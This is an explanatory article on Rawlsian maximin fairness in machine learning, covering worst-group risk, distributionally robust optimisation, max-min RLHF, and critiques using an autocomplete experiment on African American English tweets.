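# Rawlsian fairness in machine learning and the harms it may cause to racial minorities

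## Rawls's theory of justice and why machine learning researchers use it

Rawlsian fairness in machine learning judges a system by how well it works for the group it serves worst. It is named after John Rawls (1921–2002), the American political philosopher who wrote *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In the late 2010s, computer scientists began to train models using one part of his theory, a rule about the worst-off called the difference principle. Rawls wrote the rule mainly for income and wealth, but computer scientists mostly apply it to predictive accuracy. Critics doubt that a system's accuracy for a racial minority shows much about whether the system treats that minority justly.

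### The original position and the two principles

Rawls asked what terms of cooperation would be fair among free and equal citizens. He applied the question to a society's main institutions, including the constitution, the courts, property, markets and the form of the family, which he called its basic structure. People enter these institutions at birth and few can leave them, so the rules need a justification that everyone living under them could accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* traces his answer to the idea that nobody deserves to be born rich, gifted, male or white, so none of these facts is in itself a reason for institutions to favour anyone.

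Rawls turned this idea into a procedure, the original position. In this thought experiment, every citizen has a representative, and the representatives must agree, once and for all, on principles for the basic structure. They choose behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides the race, sex, class, talents and religion of the person each one represents, as well as how rich the society is. They do know general facts about economics and psychology, and that there is enough to go round but less than everyone wants. Because the representatives cannot tell which principles would favour their own clients, they cannot bargain for an advantage.

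The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains the purpose of the veil by comparing Rawls's theory with that of John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher. The parties to Locke's social contract know who they are, and Locke assumed that women, racial minorities and men without enough property would give up their equal political rights in return for the benefits of political society. Rawls blamed this result on the parties' knowledge of who they were, which allowed those with wealth and power to use their position to get better terms.

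Rawls argued that the representatives behind the veil would settle on two principles. The first gives every citizen the same basic liberties, including freedom of speech and conscience, the right to vote and the protection of the law. The second permits social and economic inequalities on two conditions. One is that positions must be open to all under fair equality of opportunity, meaning that equally talented and motivated people have the same prospects whether they start out rich or poor. The other condition, called the difference principle, is that the inequalities must work "to the greatest benefit of the least-advantaged members of society".

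Rawls puts liberties before opportunity, and opportunity before the difference principle, so a gain under a later requirement cannot justify a loss under an earlier one. For example, a government could not exempt college students from a military draft on the ground that educated civilians make the economy grow. Adrian Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* gives a clearer example, in which poor people receive welfare payments on condition that they never run for public office. This would be unjust under Rawls's theory even though the recipients would have more money.

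Rawls's principles distribute primary goods, the things every citizen needs whatever their aims in life. Besides income and wealth, they include people's basic liberties, the freedom to move around and choose their own work, and the authority attached to responsible posts. Rawls also counted the social bases of self-respect, meaning the recognition from institutions that gives people a sense of their own worth. The difference principle deals chiefly with income and wealth, which are easy to express as numbers.

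### A choice between four economies

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the principle with four imaginary economies. The figures are average incomes over a lifetime for three groups, and the last column gives their total.

| Economy | Least-advantaged group | Middle group | Most-advantaged group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| B | 12,000 | 30,000 | 80,000 | 122,000 |
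| C | 30,000 | 90,000 | 150,000 | 270,000 |
| D | 20,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 620,000 |

Someone who cares only about equality would pick A, and someone who wants the highest total would pick D. Under the difference principle, the choice is C, because the least-advantaged group does better there than under any other option. Read this way, the principle amounts to the maximin rule (maximise the minimum), which selects the option where the worst-off group has most. The rule allows a good deal of inequality. It ranks C above A although the top group in C earns five times as much as the bottom one, and it even ranks D above A and B. But it ranks D below C, because moving from C to D would cost the bottom group 10,000, even though the top group would gain 350,000.

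*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) lists maximin alongside three other rules that philosophers have proposed: the egalitarian rule (equal shares), the prioritarian rule (extra weight for gains to the worse-off) and the sufficientarian rule (everyone above some threshold). With a threshold of 15,000, C and D would be equally acceptable under the sufficientarian rule.

Rawls argued that the representatives behind the veil would use maximin to choose between his principles and the principle of average utility, which arranges society for the highest average welfare. Under average utility, the majority might gain from restricting the religious or political liberty of a weak minority, and no representative would risk their client belonging to that minority. The economist John Harsanyi disagreed, arguing that rational people behind a veil would choose average utility. A similar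 disagreement exists in machine learning, where models are by default trained to minimize average error.

### What average-loss training does to a small group

A machine learning model is a program that turns an input into a prediction. For example, it may turn a recording of speech into text, a loan application into an estimate of repayment, or half a sentence into a guess at the next word. Its predictions depend on numbers called parameters, which developers adjust during training using a large set of examples. To do this, they need a score for how bad each prediction is, called the loss. In the simplest version, the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so a group's average loss is its error rate, the share of its examples that the model gets wrong.

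Ordinary training looks for the parameters that minimise the mean loss over all examples. Papers call this empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Every example has the same weight, so a group's weight is proportional to its number of examples.

Suppose that nine-tenths of the examples come from a majority and one-tenth from a minority, and that the developers can choose between two models. The first has an error rate of 5% for the majority and 40% for the minority, or 8.5% overall. The second has error rates of 10% and 12%, or 10.2% overall. Average-loss training selects the first, even if nobody involved is prejudiced, because the minority has only a tenth of the weight in the average. Maximin selects the second because its worst-served group has an error rate of 12% instead of 40%.

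Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, call this pattern of high overall accuracy and low minority accuracy "representation disparity". They cite earlier findings of it in face recognition and in speech recognition for minority accents, among other fields. The disparity can also grow with repeated training, because people whom a system serves badly tend to stop using it. The next round of training then has fewer examples from them, and their error rate may rise again.

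### Why researchers turned to Rawls

Hashimoto and colleagues described their work as a direct instantiation of Rawls's theory, with predictive accuracy as "a resource to be allocated". They also adopted his argument about stability. Rawls thought that a society run on the difference principle would last because minorities would have reason to consent to it. Similarly, a service should retain its worst-served users more easily if it works better for them. The paper won an award at the 2018 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main meetings. In *AI Researchers Are Pushing Bias Out of Algorithms*, the computer scientist Ariel Procaccia (2019) took this as a sign that Rawls had become "AI's favorite philosopher".

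Machine learning researchers also use Rawls's veil of ignorance. *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning* (2025) treats training without group labels as a version of the veil. In one of its experiments, the labels are hidden while the model trains. The procedure uses them only afterwards, to "lift the veil" on separate data, find the third of demographic groups with the lowest accuracy, and adjust for them. The comparison is loose, because Rawls's veil prevents representatives from favouring the people they represent, and a model represents no one. Training without group labels is attractive in practice because many online services have no record of their users' race.

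Interest in Rawls has continued since the arrival of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) asks whether such a model might help people reason as the original position requires, because it has no single race, class or biography. Others question whether Rawls's theory applies to machine learning. In *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning*, Michelson (2023) points out that Rawls meant his principles for the basic structure of society, not for a single piece of software.

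### The measure and the rule

*Measuring Justice in Machine Learning* (Alan Lundgard, 2020) distinguishes two parts of a principle of distribution. The measure is what people get more or less of, and the rule determines how much of it each person should get. In "equal incomes for all", the measure is income and the rule is equality. The four economies above use the same measure but different rules. Machine learning researchers tend to treat the two as a single "fairness metric", which Lundgard argues makes it easy to take one of them for granted. A developer can switch from equal accuracy to maximin accuracy and believe they have addressed justice, without asking whether accuracy was the right measure.

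Accuracy does suit the difference principle in one respect, because finding the worst-off group requires ranking all groups on a single scale. Lundgard cites the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who argued that Rawls measured people's relative positions by income and wealth alone because he needed such a ranking, even though his list of primary goods was broader. Ranking groups by error rate is even easier, and anyone with the test data can check the result.

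Accuracy is a means to what people want from a system, such as easy conversation from a phone keyboard or a real chance of a job from a hiring system. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022), a paper on testing language models, acknowledges that metrics are often a proxy for the benefits a system's creators expect it to bring. A metric may track those benefits well for most users and badly for some.

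### Allocative and representational harm

A count of errors might miss representational harms, which demean, stereotype or erase a group. Fairness researchers commonly distinguish these from allocative harms, in which people lose a good or an opportunity, such as a loan or a job. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) credits the distinction to Solon Barocas and colleagues, and cites a search engine that returned pornographic websites for "Black girls" but not for "white girls". No one lost a loan or a job through those results, but they affect how other people regard Black girls and therefore their standing in society.

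Erasure is the least obvious item. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) describes it as a failure to represent what is distinctive about a group, by assigning it the symbols of another, typically dominant, group. The paper also says that representational harms used to be far less common than allocative ones, because most high-stakes systems scored or classified people, but that systems that generate text and images are quickly changing that.

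A single system can cause both representational and allocative harm. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes risk-scoring algorithms in the Netherlands that were based on the assumption that ethnic minorities and poor people were more likely to commit fraud. Officials used the scores to evaluate applications for childcare benefits, so a stereotype directly affected decisions about money. The terms can be confusing, because Hashimoto and colleagues use "representation disparity" to mean a gap in accuracy, which they treat as a problem of allocation.

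### African American English

Much of the evidence on these harms concerns language, especially African American English (AAE), a variety that many but not all Black Americans speak. The linguist Lisa Green, in *African American English*, describes it as a system with its own rules of sound, grammar and meaning. "They be running" means that they usually run, because "be" marks the action as habitual. Speakers may also leave out "is", as in "She working". The grammar is similar from Louisiana to Pennsylvania, but the vowels vary by region. Other writers call the variety African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or African American Language (AAL). Some use the term White Mainstream English for Standard American English (SAE), the variety used in schools and by newsreaders.

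According to APiCS Online's *Survey chapter* on AAE, some people speak it natively, to varying degrees, and others speak it only within certain close networks. A test of how well a system handles AAE is therefore only an approximate measure of how well it serves Black users, but researchers often have to rely on it.

Many people have mistaken AAE for bad English. In December 1996 the school board of Oakland, California, voted to recognise the variety and take it into account in teaching SAE, and a national argument followed. The Linguistic Society of America's *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997) called the variety "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties", and called descriptions such as "slang" and "broken English" "incorrect and demeaning". By that standard, software that marks a correct AAE sentence as a mistake demeans its writer as well as inconveniencing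 them.

### The dispute

If a developer trains a language system by maximin and the error rate for AAE speakers falls, the system has improved on the chosen measure, and this may help people whose words it kept getting wrong. Lundgard objects that a fair rule does not help if it is applied to the wrong measure. An accurate prediction of someone's dialect can still strike that person as a stereotype. Lundgard names two harms that such a system could cause racial minorities and that an error rate does not measure. One is stereotype threat, the hypothesis that fear of confirming a negative stereotype about one's group impairs performance. The other is discourse inequality, an unequal standing in communication, where some people's way of speaking is more likely than others' to be misunderstood, disbelieved or penalized.

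This argument rests on plausibility, since Lundgard had no data from AAE speakers and wrote that their preferences remained an open question. The objection also contains two claims. The weaker is that maximin training on accuracy leaves some harms unchanged, which is easy to believe of almost any single measure. The stronger is that the training can cause new harms, leaving the group the rule was meant to protect worse off in ways that accuracy doesn't measure.

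## Turning the difference principle into a training objective

Whether maximin training could harm the people it favours depends partly on who those people are. Developers often do not know their users' race, so many methods treat whoever has the highest loss as the worst-off group, which may or may not be a racial minority.

### Worst-group risk

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, and let R_k(θ) be the expected loss of group k, meaning its average loss over a very large number of examples. Hashimoto and colleagues aim to control the largest of these group averages, the worst-group risk:

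R_max(θ) = max_k R_k(θ)

Maximin training looks for the θ that minimises R_max. Rawls maximised the minimum share of goods. Since lower loss is better, training minimises the maximum loss instead, and many papers call this rule "minimax". Average-loss training minimises α_1R_1 + α_2R_2 + …, where α_k is group k's share of the examples. Of the two models compared earlier, the one with error rates of 5% and 40% has an R_max of 40%, and the one with error rates of 10% and 12% has an R_max of 12%. The size of each group doesn't affect this comparison.

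### When developers know the groups

If every training example carries a group label, a developer can calculate each group's loss and train against the highest. Researchers call this aim minimax group fairness. The usual method is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026), a paper on medical data, writes as:

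min over f, max over λ, of Σ_g λ_g L_g(f)

Here f is the model, L_g(f) is its expected loss on group g, and the λ_g are group weights that add up to 1. Average-loss training fixes the weights at the groups' shares of the data. Group DRO uses the weights that make the total largest, which puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss, since any weight on a group with lower loss would lower the total. In practice, training alternates between moving weight towards the groups whose loss is currently high and adjusting the model's parameters to reduce the weighted loss.

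A model can be trained with group labels and then used without them, as in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026), so a service of this kind would not have to ask its users their race. But someone still has to label the training data. *ProME* (2026) describes such labels as costly or infeasible to collect for large datasets, and the law can also restrict their collection. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) points out that American creditors must treat applicants fairly without collecting or using information about their race.

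Even with perfect labels, the method controls the loss only on the training data, but users care about new cases. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that a low training loss for a minority does not guarantee high accuracy on unseen examples. A large model can memorise the few examples it has from a small group.

### Hidden groups and users who leave

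Hashimoto and colleagues took on the harder case, in which the developer knows neither who belongs to which group nor how many groups there are. They also let the groups change size. In each round, some users stay, some leave and new ones arrive, and the developer then retrains the model on the data of whoever is there. If group k has n_k users, its number in the next round is

n_k × ν(R_k) + b_k

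where ν(R_k) is the fraction who stay, which falls as the group's risk rises, and b_k is the number of newcomers.

This effect can be strong. Suppose that the share of users who leave each round equals the error rate, and that two groups each gain 1,000 newcomers per round. Each group's size settles where departures equal arrivals, which is 20,000 users at an error rate of 5% and 2,500 at 40%. The group with the higher error rate then supplies half of the newcomers but only 11% of the data. With error rates of 10% and 12%, the groups would settle at 10,000 and about 8,300 users. These figures assume fixed error rates, and retraining would probably widen the gap.

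Hashimoto and colleagues call this feedback "disparity amplification" and show that it can start even when groups are equal. In one simulation, two groups began with 1,000 users each, and a single model served both well. Chance differences in accuracy left one group slightly smaller, retraining then favoured the larger group, and after 500 rounds the smaller group had almost disappeared from the data.

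The paper also gives a simpler example that can be worked by hand. A model must output one number. One group of users wants −1, the other wants 1, and each user's loss is the squared distance between the output and the number they want. When the groups are the same size, training on average loss gives an output of 0, and everyone has a loss of 1. If a few extra users from the first group happen to stay, the output moves towards −1. That group's loss falls, more of its members stay, and the output moves further. For one plausible rate of leaving, the paper proves that any small imbalance grows and that, besides 0, the output can rest only at −1 or 1, where it suits a single group.

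The argument depends on dissatisfied people being able to leave. That is a reasonable assumption for a phone keyboard, but a defendant cannot opt out of a court's risk score. The feedback is therefore a stronger reason to use maximin in consumer services than elsewhere.

### Protecting a group nobody can see

Without group labels, nobody can measure R_max directly. Hashimoto and colleagues instead train the model to minimize its worst loss across all reweightings of the data within a set limit. One possible reweighting gives the majority's examples no weight, leaving only the minority's. If the limit is wide enough to include this reweighting, the worst reweighted loss must be at least as high as the minority's loss. Reducing the worst reweighted loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the minority's loss, even though the developer never learns who the minority are.

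The limit is defined using the chi-square divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Let P be the distribution of all the data and P_k the distribution of group k's data. For each example, let w be the ratio of its probability under P_k to its probability under P. The divergence of P_k from P is the average of (w − 1)² over P. A chi-square ball of radius r contains every reweighting whose divergence from P is at most r.

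The radius r must be large enough to include a group whose share of the data is α. An example can be at most 1/α times as common within the group as in the data overall, so w cannot exceed 1/α. For a minority, (w − 1)² therefore never exceeds (1/α − 1)², which Hashimoto and colleagues use as their radius. If the group makes up a tenth of the data, w is at most 10 and the radius is 9², or 81.

But the divergence is an average, and w cannot be 10 everywhere. Suppose the two groups' data do not overlap. On the minority's tenth of the data, w is 10 and (w − 1)² is 81. On the other nine-tenths, w is 0 and (w − 1)² is 1. The average is 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 × 1 = 9, and any overlap would lower it. In general, because w averages 1, the divergence is the average of w², less 1. Since w also never exceeds 1/α, the average of w² is at most 1/α. The exact divergence is therefore at most 1/α − 1, which is 9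 when α is 0.1.

The larger radius is still valid because its ball still contains the right reweighting, but it also contains many irrelevant ones. Putting all the weight evenly on a fraction s of the data takes a radius of 1/s − 1. A radius of 9 therefore allows all the weight to fall on a tenth of the data, as intended, while a radius of 81 allows it to fall on one part in 82, or about 1.2%.

Suppose a service has 1,000 users. A hundred belong to a minority and have a loss of 0.6 each. Thirteen majority users have garbled data and a loss of 1, and everyone else has a loss of 0.2. The true worst-group risk is 0.6. With a radius of 9, the worst reweighted loss is about 0.69, and it would fall to about 0.62 if the minority's loss fell to 0.5. With a radius of 81, all the weight can fall on the thirteen garbled records, so the developer would be training the model on those errors. The worst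 reweighted loss is then 1, and improving the model for the minority would not lower it.

### The threshold η

Searching through every reweighting would be impractical, but the problem has an equivalent form, called its dual, that needs only the original data. For a ball of radius r, the worst reweighted loss equals the smallest value, over all thresholds η, of

C × √(mean of [loss − η]₊²) + η

where [x]₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and C = √(1 + r). (The paper prints the larger constant √(1 + 2r), which fits a definition of the divergence that is half as large. The constant makes no difference to the ranking of models at a fixed η.) Examples with a loss below η drop out altogether. Above η, the formula squares the excess, so an example that is 0.4 over the threshold counts sixteen times as much as one that is 0.1 over.

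Take ten users and two possible models, with η set at 0.5:

| | Loss of nine users | Loss of the tenth | Mean loss | Mean squared excess over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.016 |
| Model Y | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.001 |

Average-loss training picks Model X because its average loss is 0.27, compared with 0.33 for Model Y. Under the robust objective, the nine well-served users add nothing in either model. The tenth user's excess is 0.4 in Model X and 0.1 in Model Y. Squaring these and dividing by ten gives 0.016 and 0.001, so the robust objective picks Model Y. With the exact radius of 9, C is √10. The full formula then gives 0.9 for Model X and 0.6 for Model Y, which are the worst-served user's losses.

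The bound is this tight because everyone within each group has the same loss. Hashimoto and colleagues say that it loosens when losses vary a lot within a group, and that the worst case is a group that is generally well served but has a small tail of very high losses. In that case, the method helps people whose group is already doing well.

In practice, the researchers treat η as a setting for the developer to tune, so nobody has to use a radius of 81. But a higher η concentrates training on fewer people, and a developer without group labels cannot directly check whether those people are the minority. In the simulation, where the researchers knew the groups, the method worked well. Average-loss training lost accuracy on the minority after about 300 rounds in most runs, whereas the robust model kept it at about 80%. Accuracy was 75% even for a group that made up 1% of the data. The method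 also raised satisfaction in a trial of text autocomplete on AAE tweets.

### Equal opportunity and the "Rawls error rate"

Other researchers have formalised different parts of Rawls's theory, or the same part with different groups. *Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) studies bandit problems, in which an algorithm must make choices while it is still learning which ones work best. A lender, for instance, finds out whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. The paper's rule is that the algorithm must never favour a worse applicant over a better one, even while it is uncertain which is which. The algorithm must therefore treat applicants alike until it has enough data to tell them apart, which slows learning. The paper proves that for some problems, learning under this rule takes exponentially longer than ordinary learning in the worst case.

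Hashimoto and colleagues connect this work to Rawls's principle of equality of opportunity. The match is only partial, because Rawls's principle is meant to offset a poor start in life, while the bandit rule uses each applicant's current quality without adjusting for such a start. If poverty has made someone less likely to repay a loan, the algorithm may rank that person lower and still count as fair.

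*Rawlsian Fair Adaptation of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Shah, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) keeps the difference principle but divides people more finely, by both protected attribute and correct answer. A lending model that covers Black and white applicants would have four groups: Black applicants who would repay, Black applicants who would not, and the same two for white applicants. The "Rawls classifier" minimizes the highest error rate among these groups, and that minimum is the "Rawls error rate". The finer division matters because, if few Black applicants would repay, a model can reject most of those who would and still be accurate for Black applicants overall.

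Shah and colleagues prefer this rule to a requirement of equal error rates, because equalising them sometimes requires making every group worse off. Their practical method keeps the original model and changes only how its scores or internal features turn into decisions. On a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, two of their three variants cut the highest group error rate by 10–15% compared with the alternatives. Each group consisted of comments containing a word such as "gay", "muslim" or "black", so the groups reflect whom the comments are about rather than who wrote or read them.

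Wang and colleagues also get the rule wrong in their survey. They formalise Rawlsian fairness as minimising the variance of average utility between groups and say that this agrees with the maximin intuition, but the two can conflict. Among the four economies described earlier, A has the lowest variance because everyone has 10,000, but Rawls's principle ranks it last. A model that is wrong 40% of the time for everybody would also have zero variance.

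### Max-min rewards for chatbots

A chatbot has no single right answer to predict, so error rates are hard to apply to it. Developers usually adjust chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People are shown pairs of responses and choose the one they prefer from each. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by scoring each response, and developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. With one reward model for everyone, a group's influence depends on how much of the data it supplied. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) calls this a failure of procedure because it puts minorities at a disadvantage even when their preferences are perfectly consistent.

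In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) gave each group its own reward model and trained the chatbot to maximise the average reward of the group where it was lowest, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original chatbot. They credit the rule to the egalitarian principle in Amartya Sen's work on social choice. It is mathematically the same maximin rule, with reward in place of accuracy.

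If the groups are unknown, the method infers them. It assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the people assigned to it, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Each step of the chatbot's training then finds the group with the lowest reward and adjusts the chatbot to raise that reward.

In the main experiments, GPT-4 stood in for the human judges, following instructions to prefer one style of answer or another. When two such groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted one group's choices 70% of the time and the other's 67%. When the second group outnumbered the first by ten to one, accuracy for the first fell to 42%, worse than guessing, while accuracy for the second rose to 72%. The researchers then measured how often each group would prefer the trained chatbot's answers to those of the untrained one. Ordinary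 training on the ten-to-one data gave win rates of 55% for the majority and 45% for the minority, while max-min training gave 57.5% and 60%. The test used only 50 prompts, so small differences mean little, but the minority's gain of 15 points is large, and on these figures the majority did no worse.

The formula compares rewards between groups, but separately trained reward models have no built-in common scale. A reward model learns from choices between two responses, and its prediction depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model would leave all its predictions unchanged, but it could change which group has the lowest reward. Rawls could compare people's incomes in dollars, but here somebody has to choose a common scale before comparing the groups.

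Max-min training also works less well when the minority is small. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the smaller of the original experiments with minorities of different sizes and found that max-min training needed a minority share of about 20% to bring the two groups near parity. Each reward model learns only from its own group, so the estimates of what people want are poorest for the smallest groups, even when the rule gives those groups priority.

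The proposed remedy is to learn what the groups have in common from everyone's data, and only the differences from each group's own data. In a film-review task with a minority of 1%, this raised the minority's average score from 0.59 to 0.69, compared with 0.81 for training with perfect knowledge of its preferences. In a mathematics task with a minority of 5%, the score rose from 0.14 to 0.29. But at shares of 15% and 20% in the same task, the original method did better (0.32 against 0.28, and 0.30 against 0.27). These groups were also simulated. The minority in the mathematics task was assigned a preference for long, step-by-step explanations, and the experiments did not survey any real minority about its preferences.

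### Where the methods stand

Research on worst-group training is active, but it has not replaced average-loss training, which *RobustDebias* (2026) describes as still the general objective for large language models. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee and colleagues call max-min reward the de facto framework among researchers who treat diverse preferences as a fairness problem. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes some of the work connecting chatbot training to social choice as not yet settled practice.

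Newer proposals often soften the rule or replace it. *APPA* (2026) combines the groups' rewards with a formula that adapts during training, and reports both the average and the lowest group score. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) returns to equality by requiring the reward model to perform about equally well for every group.

For classifiers, *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) lists several less demanding alternatives to group DRO. One retrains only the last layer of a finished model on data with equal numbers from each group. Another guesses the groups, for example by treating the examples that an ordinary model gets wrong as a group. The paper uses a different measure for its own systems, which output a set of possible answers. It measures how often that set includes the right one. On that measure, adjusting the sets after training helped the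 worst-served group more than robust training did. A method's ranking can therefore depend on the measure, even when the goal is still to help the worst-served group.

Much of this research has little to do with justice. Waterbirds, a standard test for worst-group methods, consists of pictures of birds grouped by type of bird and background. Models are usually least accurate on waterbirds shown on land. The same mathematics applies to birds and to racial minorities, so a good result on such a test supports the optimisation method but doesn't show whether accuracy is what a minority needs.

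### Who counts as worst-off

Rawls identified the least advantaged mainly by income and wealth, while DRO without labels identifies them by their high loss. These two groups can be entirely different. For example, a wealthy surgeon who dictates the names of rare drugs may have a much higher loss than a poor speaker of AAE whose messages are short and predictable.

Wang and colleagues warn that in classification the "least advantaged" may be mostly the cases the model got wrong, and that improving those cases may do nothing for disadvantaged communities. This is nearly unavoidable when the loss only counts errors, because the worst-case reweighting moves weight onto the errors regardless of which group they come from. Hashimoto and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They call their method unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions, because the minorities implied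 by the training may differ from groups known to have suffered historical bias. They add that malicious users could create high-loss data that looks just like a minority's.

Group labels solve this problem but not the extreme aversion to risk that critics saw in maximin, which the paper lists among the objections it inherits from Rawls. Noisy recordings make some speech harder to transcribe. Suppose that training could lower the worst group's error rate from 31% to 30% only by raising everyone else's from 5% to 25%. Maximin requires the change. Rawls could reply that his principle governs a whole society's institutions, where such trades are rare, but a developer who applies it to one model can't assume they are rare there.

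### Two loopholes

Critics have also argued that the difference principle is too permissive for language technology, because it allows inequality whenever the worst-off benefit. Subgroup test ballooning is one of two practices they say developers can defend in its terms. A company builds a product first for the people readiest to adopt it, often young city-dwellers who speak English. The defence is that quick feedback from these users speeds up development, which will eventually benefit everyone. The critics' example is a Danish speech recogniser that a company developed with recordings of people aged 20 to 30 from the largest cities. It worked well for people like them and very badly for others.

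The defence is weak as a reading of Rawls. The principle requires the inequality to benefit the least advantaged, and a plan to include them later does not meet that condition unless the company carries it out. The critics say there is little evidence that companies usually do. But the training objective has no term for time or for promises, so a developer can minimise R_max over the groups in today's data and postpone including the others.

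The other practice, snapshot-representative evaluation, means testing a system on a representative sample of its current users. That sample leaves out people who gave up on the system or never found it usable. This gap also affects Hashimoto and colleagues' method. It can keep a small group from shrinking, but reweighting the data cannot bring back a group with no users, because that group contributes no losses.

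The critics would replace maximin with roughly equal performance across groups. That would close both loopholes, since a company could no longer justify a large gap by its future benefits. But it would bring back the problem Shah and colleagues raise, because a company can equalise performance by making the product worse for those it serves well. It also would not settle what to measure. The critics describe a translation system that scores equally well for readers with and without dyslexia but produces text that dyslexic readers find hard to use. They blame the metric and still count the model as fair, much as Lundgard distinguishes the measure from the rule.

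### General-purpose language models

All these methods assume that a group has a definite expected loss. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, doubt that this holds for general-purpose language models. A court can check a risk score against the population of its own district, but a chatbot drafts emails, answers medical questions and screens job applications for people all over the world, so there is no obvious population to test it on. They cite earlier theoretical work showing that no useful model can be fair across every population it might be applied to.

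Fairness requirements also conflict between tasks. A lender may need to ignore an applicant's sex, while a doctor may need to know a patient's. Removing this information from a model to make it fair in lending could make it worse in medicine. Anthis and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee a language model's fairness in general, including by criteria that give priority to the worst-off group. They did not develop the argument mathematically, and they allow that a new framework might overcome the problem.

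Maximin is difficult to apply when R_k is an average over whatever group k's members use the system for. For autocomplete, a developer can approximate this average with a sample of their messages. For a chatbot, it depends on how often they ask for legal advice, homework help or a joke, and a different mix of requests could change which group is worst-off. Anthis and colleagues recommend evaluating models in particular contexts instead, with the participation of the people affected. Worst-group risk makes sense in a particular context because a developer can identify whose loss is being measured and what they were trying to do.

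## The autocomplete experiment and the objection to accuracy as a measure

A phone keyboard that suggests words is a context of this kind, because the user is trying to write a message and a good suggestion saves some typing. Hashimoto and colleagues used autocomplete to test their robust training method on people. Lundgard later used the same experiment as a case study for the objection to accuracy as a measure.

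### How the experiment worked

The researchers used tweets that an earlier project had divided by the estimated race of the writer. They treated tweets from the African American group as AAE and those from the white group as SAE. They built five training sets from these, in which AAE made up 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90% of the 366,361 tweets. They trained two autocomplete models on each set, one by average loss and the other by the robust method, for ten models in total.

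All ten were bigram models, which are among the simplest language models. A bigram model predicts the next word from the previous word alone, based on the word pairs in its training data. After "she", a model trained on little AAE will strongly favour words such as "is" and "was", while one trained on more will also give some weight to "be" or "working".

Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small online tasks, tested the systems. Each worker received ten tweets, either all AAE or all SAE, that were not in the models' training data. The worker retyped them by clicking an on-screen keyboard with a mouse while suggestions appeared in a drop-down menu. In a survey afterward, workers rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and answered yes or no to whether they would use such a system. Fifty workers tested each combination of system and tweet type, for a total of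 1,000 responses.

The robust method raised median satisfaction for the AAE tweets from 3.7 to 4.0. It also raised retention, the share of workers who said yes, from 70% to 85%. Both fell slightly for the SAE tweets.

If each retention figure came from a single group of only fifty people, the gap would be seven or eight people, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in fifteen. The published estimates should be somewhat less affected by chance because they draw on results from all five AAE shares.

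The researchers also wanted to know how the numbers of users would change over time. They judged it too expensive to keep the systems running, retrain them repeatedly and count who left, so they simulated this instead. They fitted curves to the survey results to estimate satisfaction and retention at any share of AAE, and put these estimates into their equation for the size of each group.

In that equation, small differences in retention compound. If 1,000 people join a group each round, the group settles at about 3,300 users when 70% of its members stay each round and at about 6,700 when 85% stay. An improvement of 15 points could therefore double the number of AAE users in the long run if people behave as they answered, though the experiment did not observe anyone actually staying or leaving.

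### Whose satisfaction the ratings measured

As Lundgard points out, the researchers collected no demographic information about the workers. Workers who retyped AAE tweets stood in for AAE speakers, whatever variety of English they spoke themselves. Lundgard argues that the experiment therefore supports no conclusions about whether AAE speakers want more accurate predictions.

That seems right about their attitudes. The experiment gives some evidence that the robust models suit AAE text better, and a better fit should save effort for anyone who writes it. But a person copying someone else's tweet has little reason to feel that the keyboard has made an assumption about them.

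The survey's wording adds to the difficulty, because the retention question asked whether workers would use the suggestions for their "own writing task". Workers who did not speak AAE had just copied ten AAE tweets and then judged the system for their own messages in a different variety of English. A yes from them is poor evidence that an AAE speaker would keep using the system.

It is also unclear which survey question produced the satisfaction scores. One asked how satisfied workers were with the suggestions, and another asked how happy they were with the task as a whole. According to the paper's appendix, the scores came from the second question, but a caption beside the survey identifies the first as the satisfaction measure. Answers to the second could also reflect the pay or the tedium of entering ten tweets with a mouse.

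Hashimoto and colleagues found the high satisfaction with the AAE tweets counterintuitive. They explained it by citing the workers' written comments, which suggested that people valued completions of "slang" more than completions of common words. The task instructions had used the same word, warning workers that the tweets might contain "offensive text and slang". Some of the tweets no doubt contained slang, but "slang" is a poor label for AAE as a whole, as the Linguistic Society of America's resolution had made clear two decades earlier.

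The comments may have a simpler explanation. A worker copying an unfamiliar spelling has to check it letter by letter, so they are relieved when the whole word appears in the menu. AAE speakers typing their own words would already know the spelling and gain less from seeing it there.

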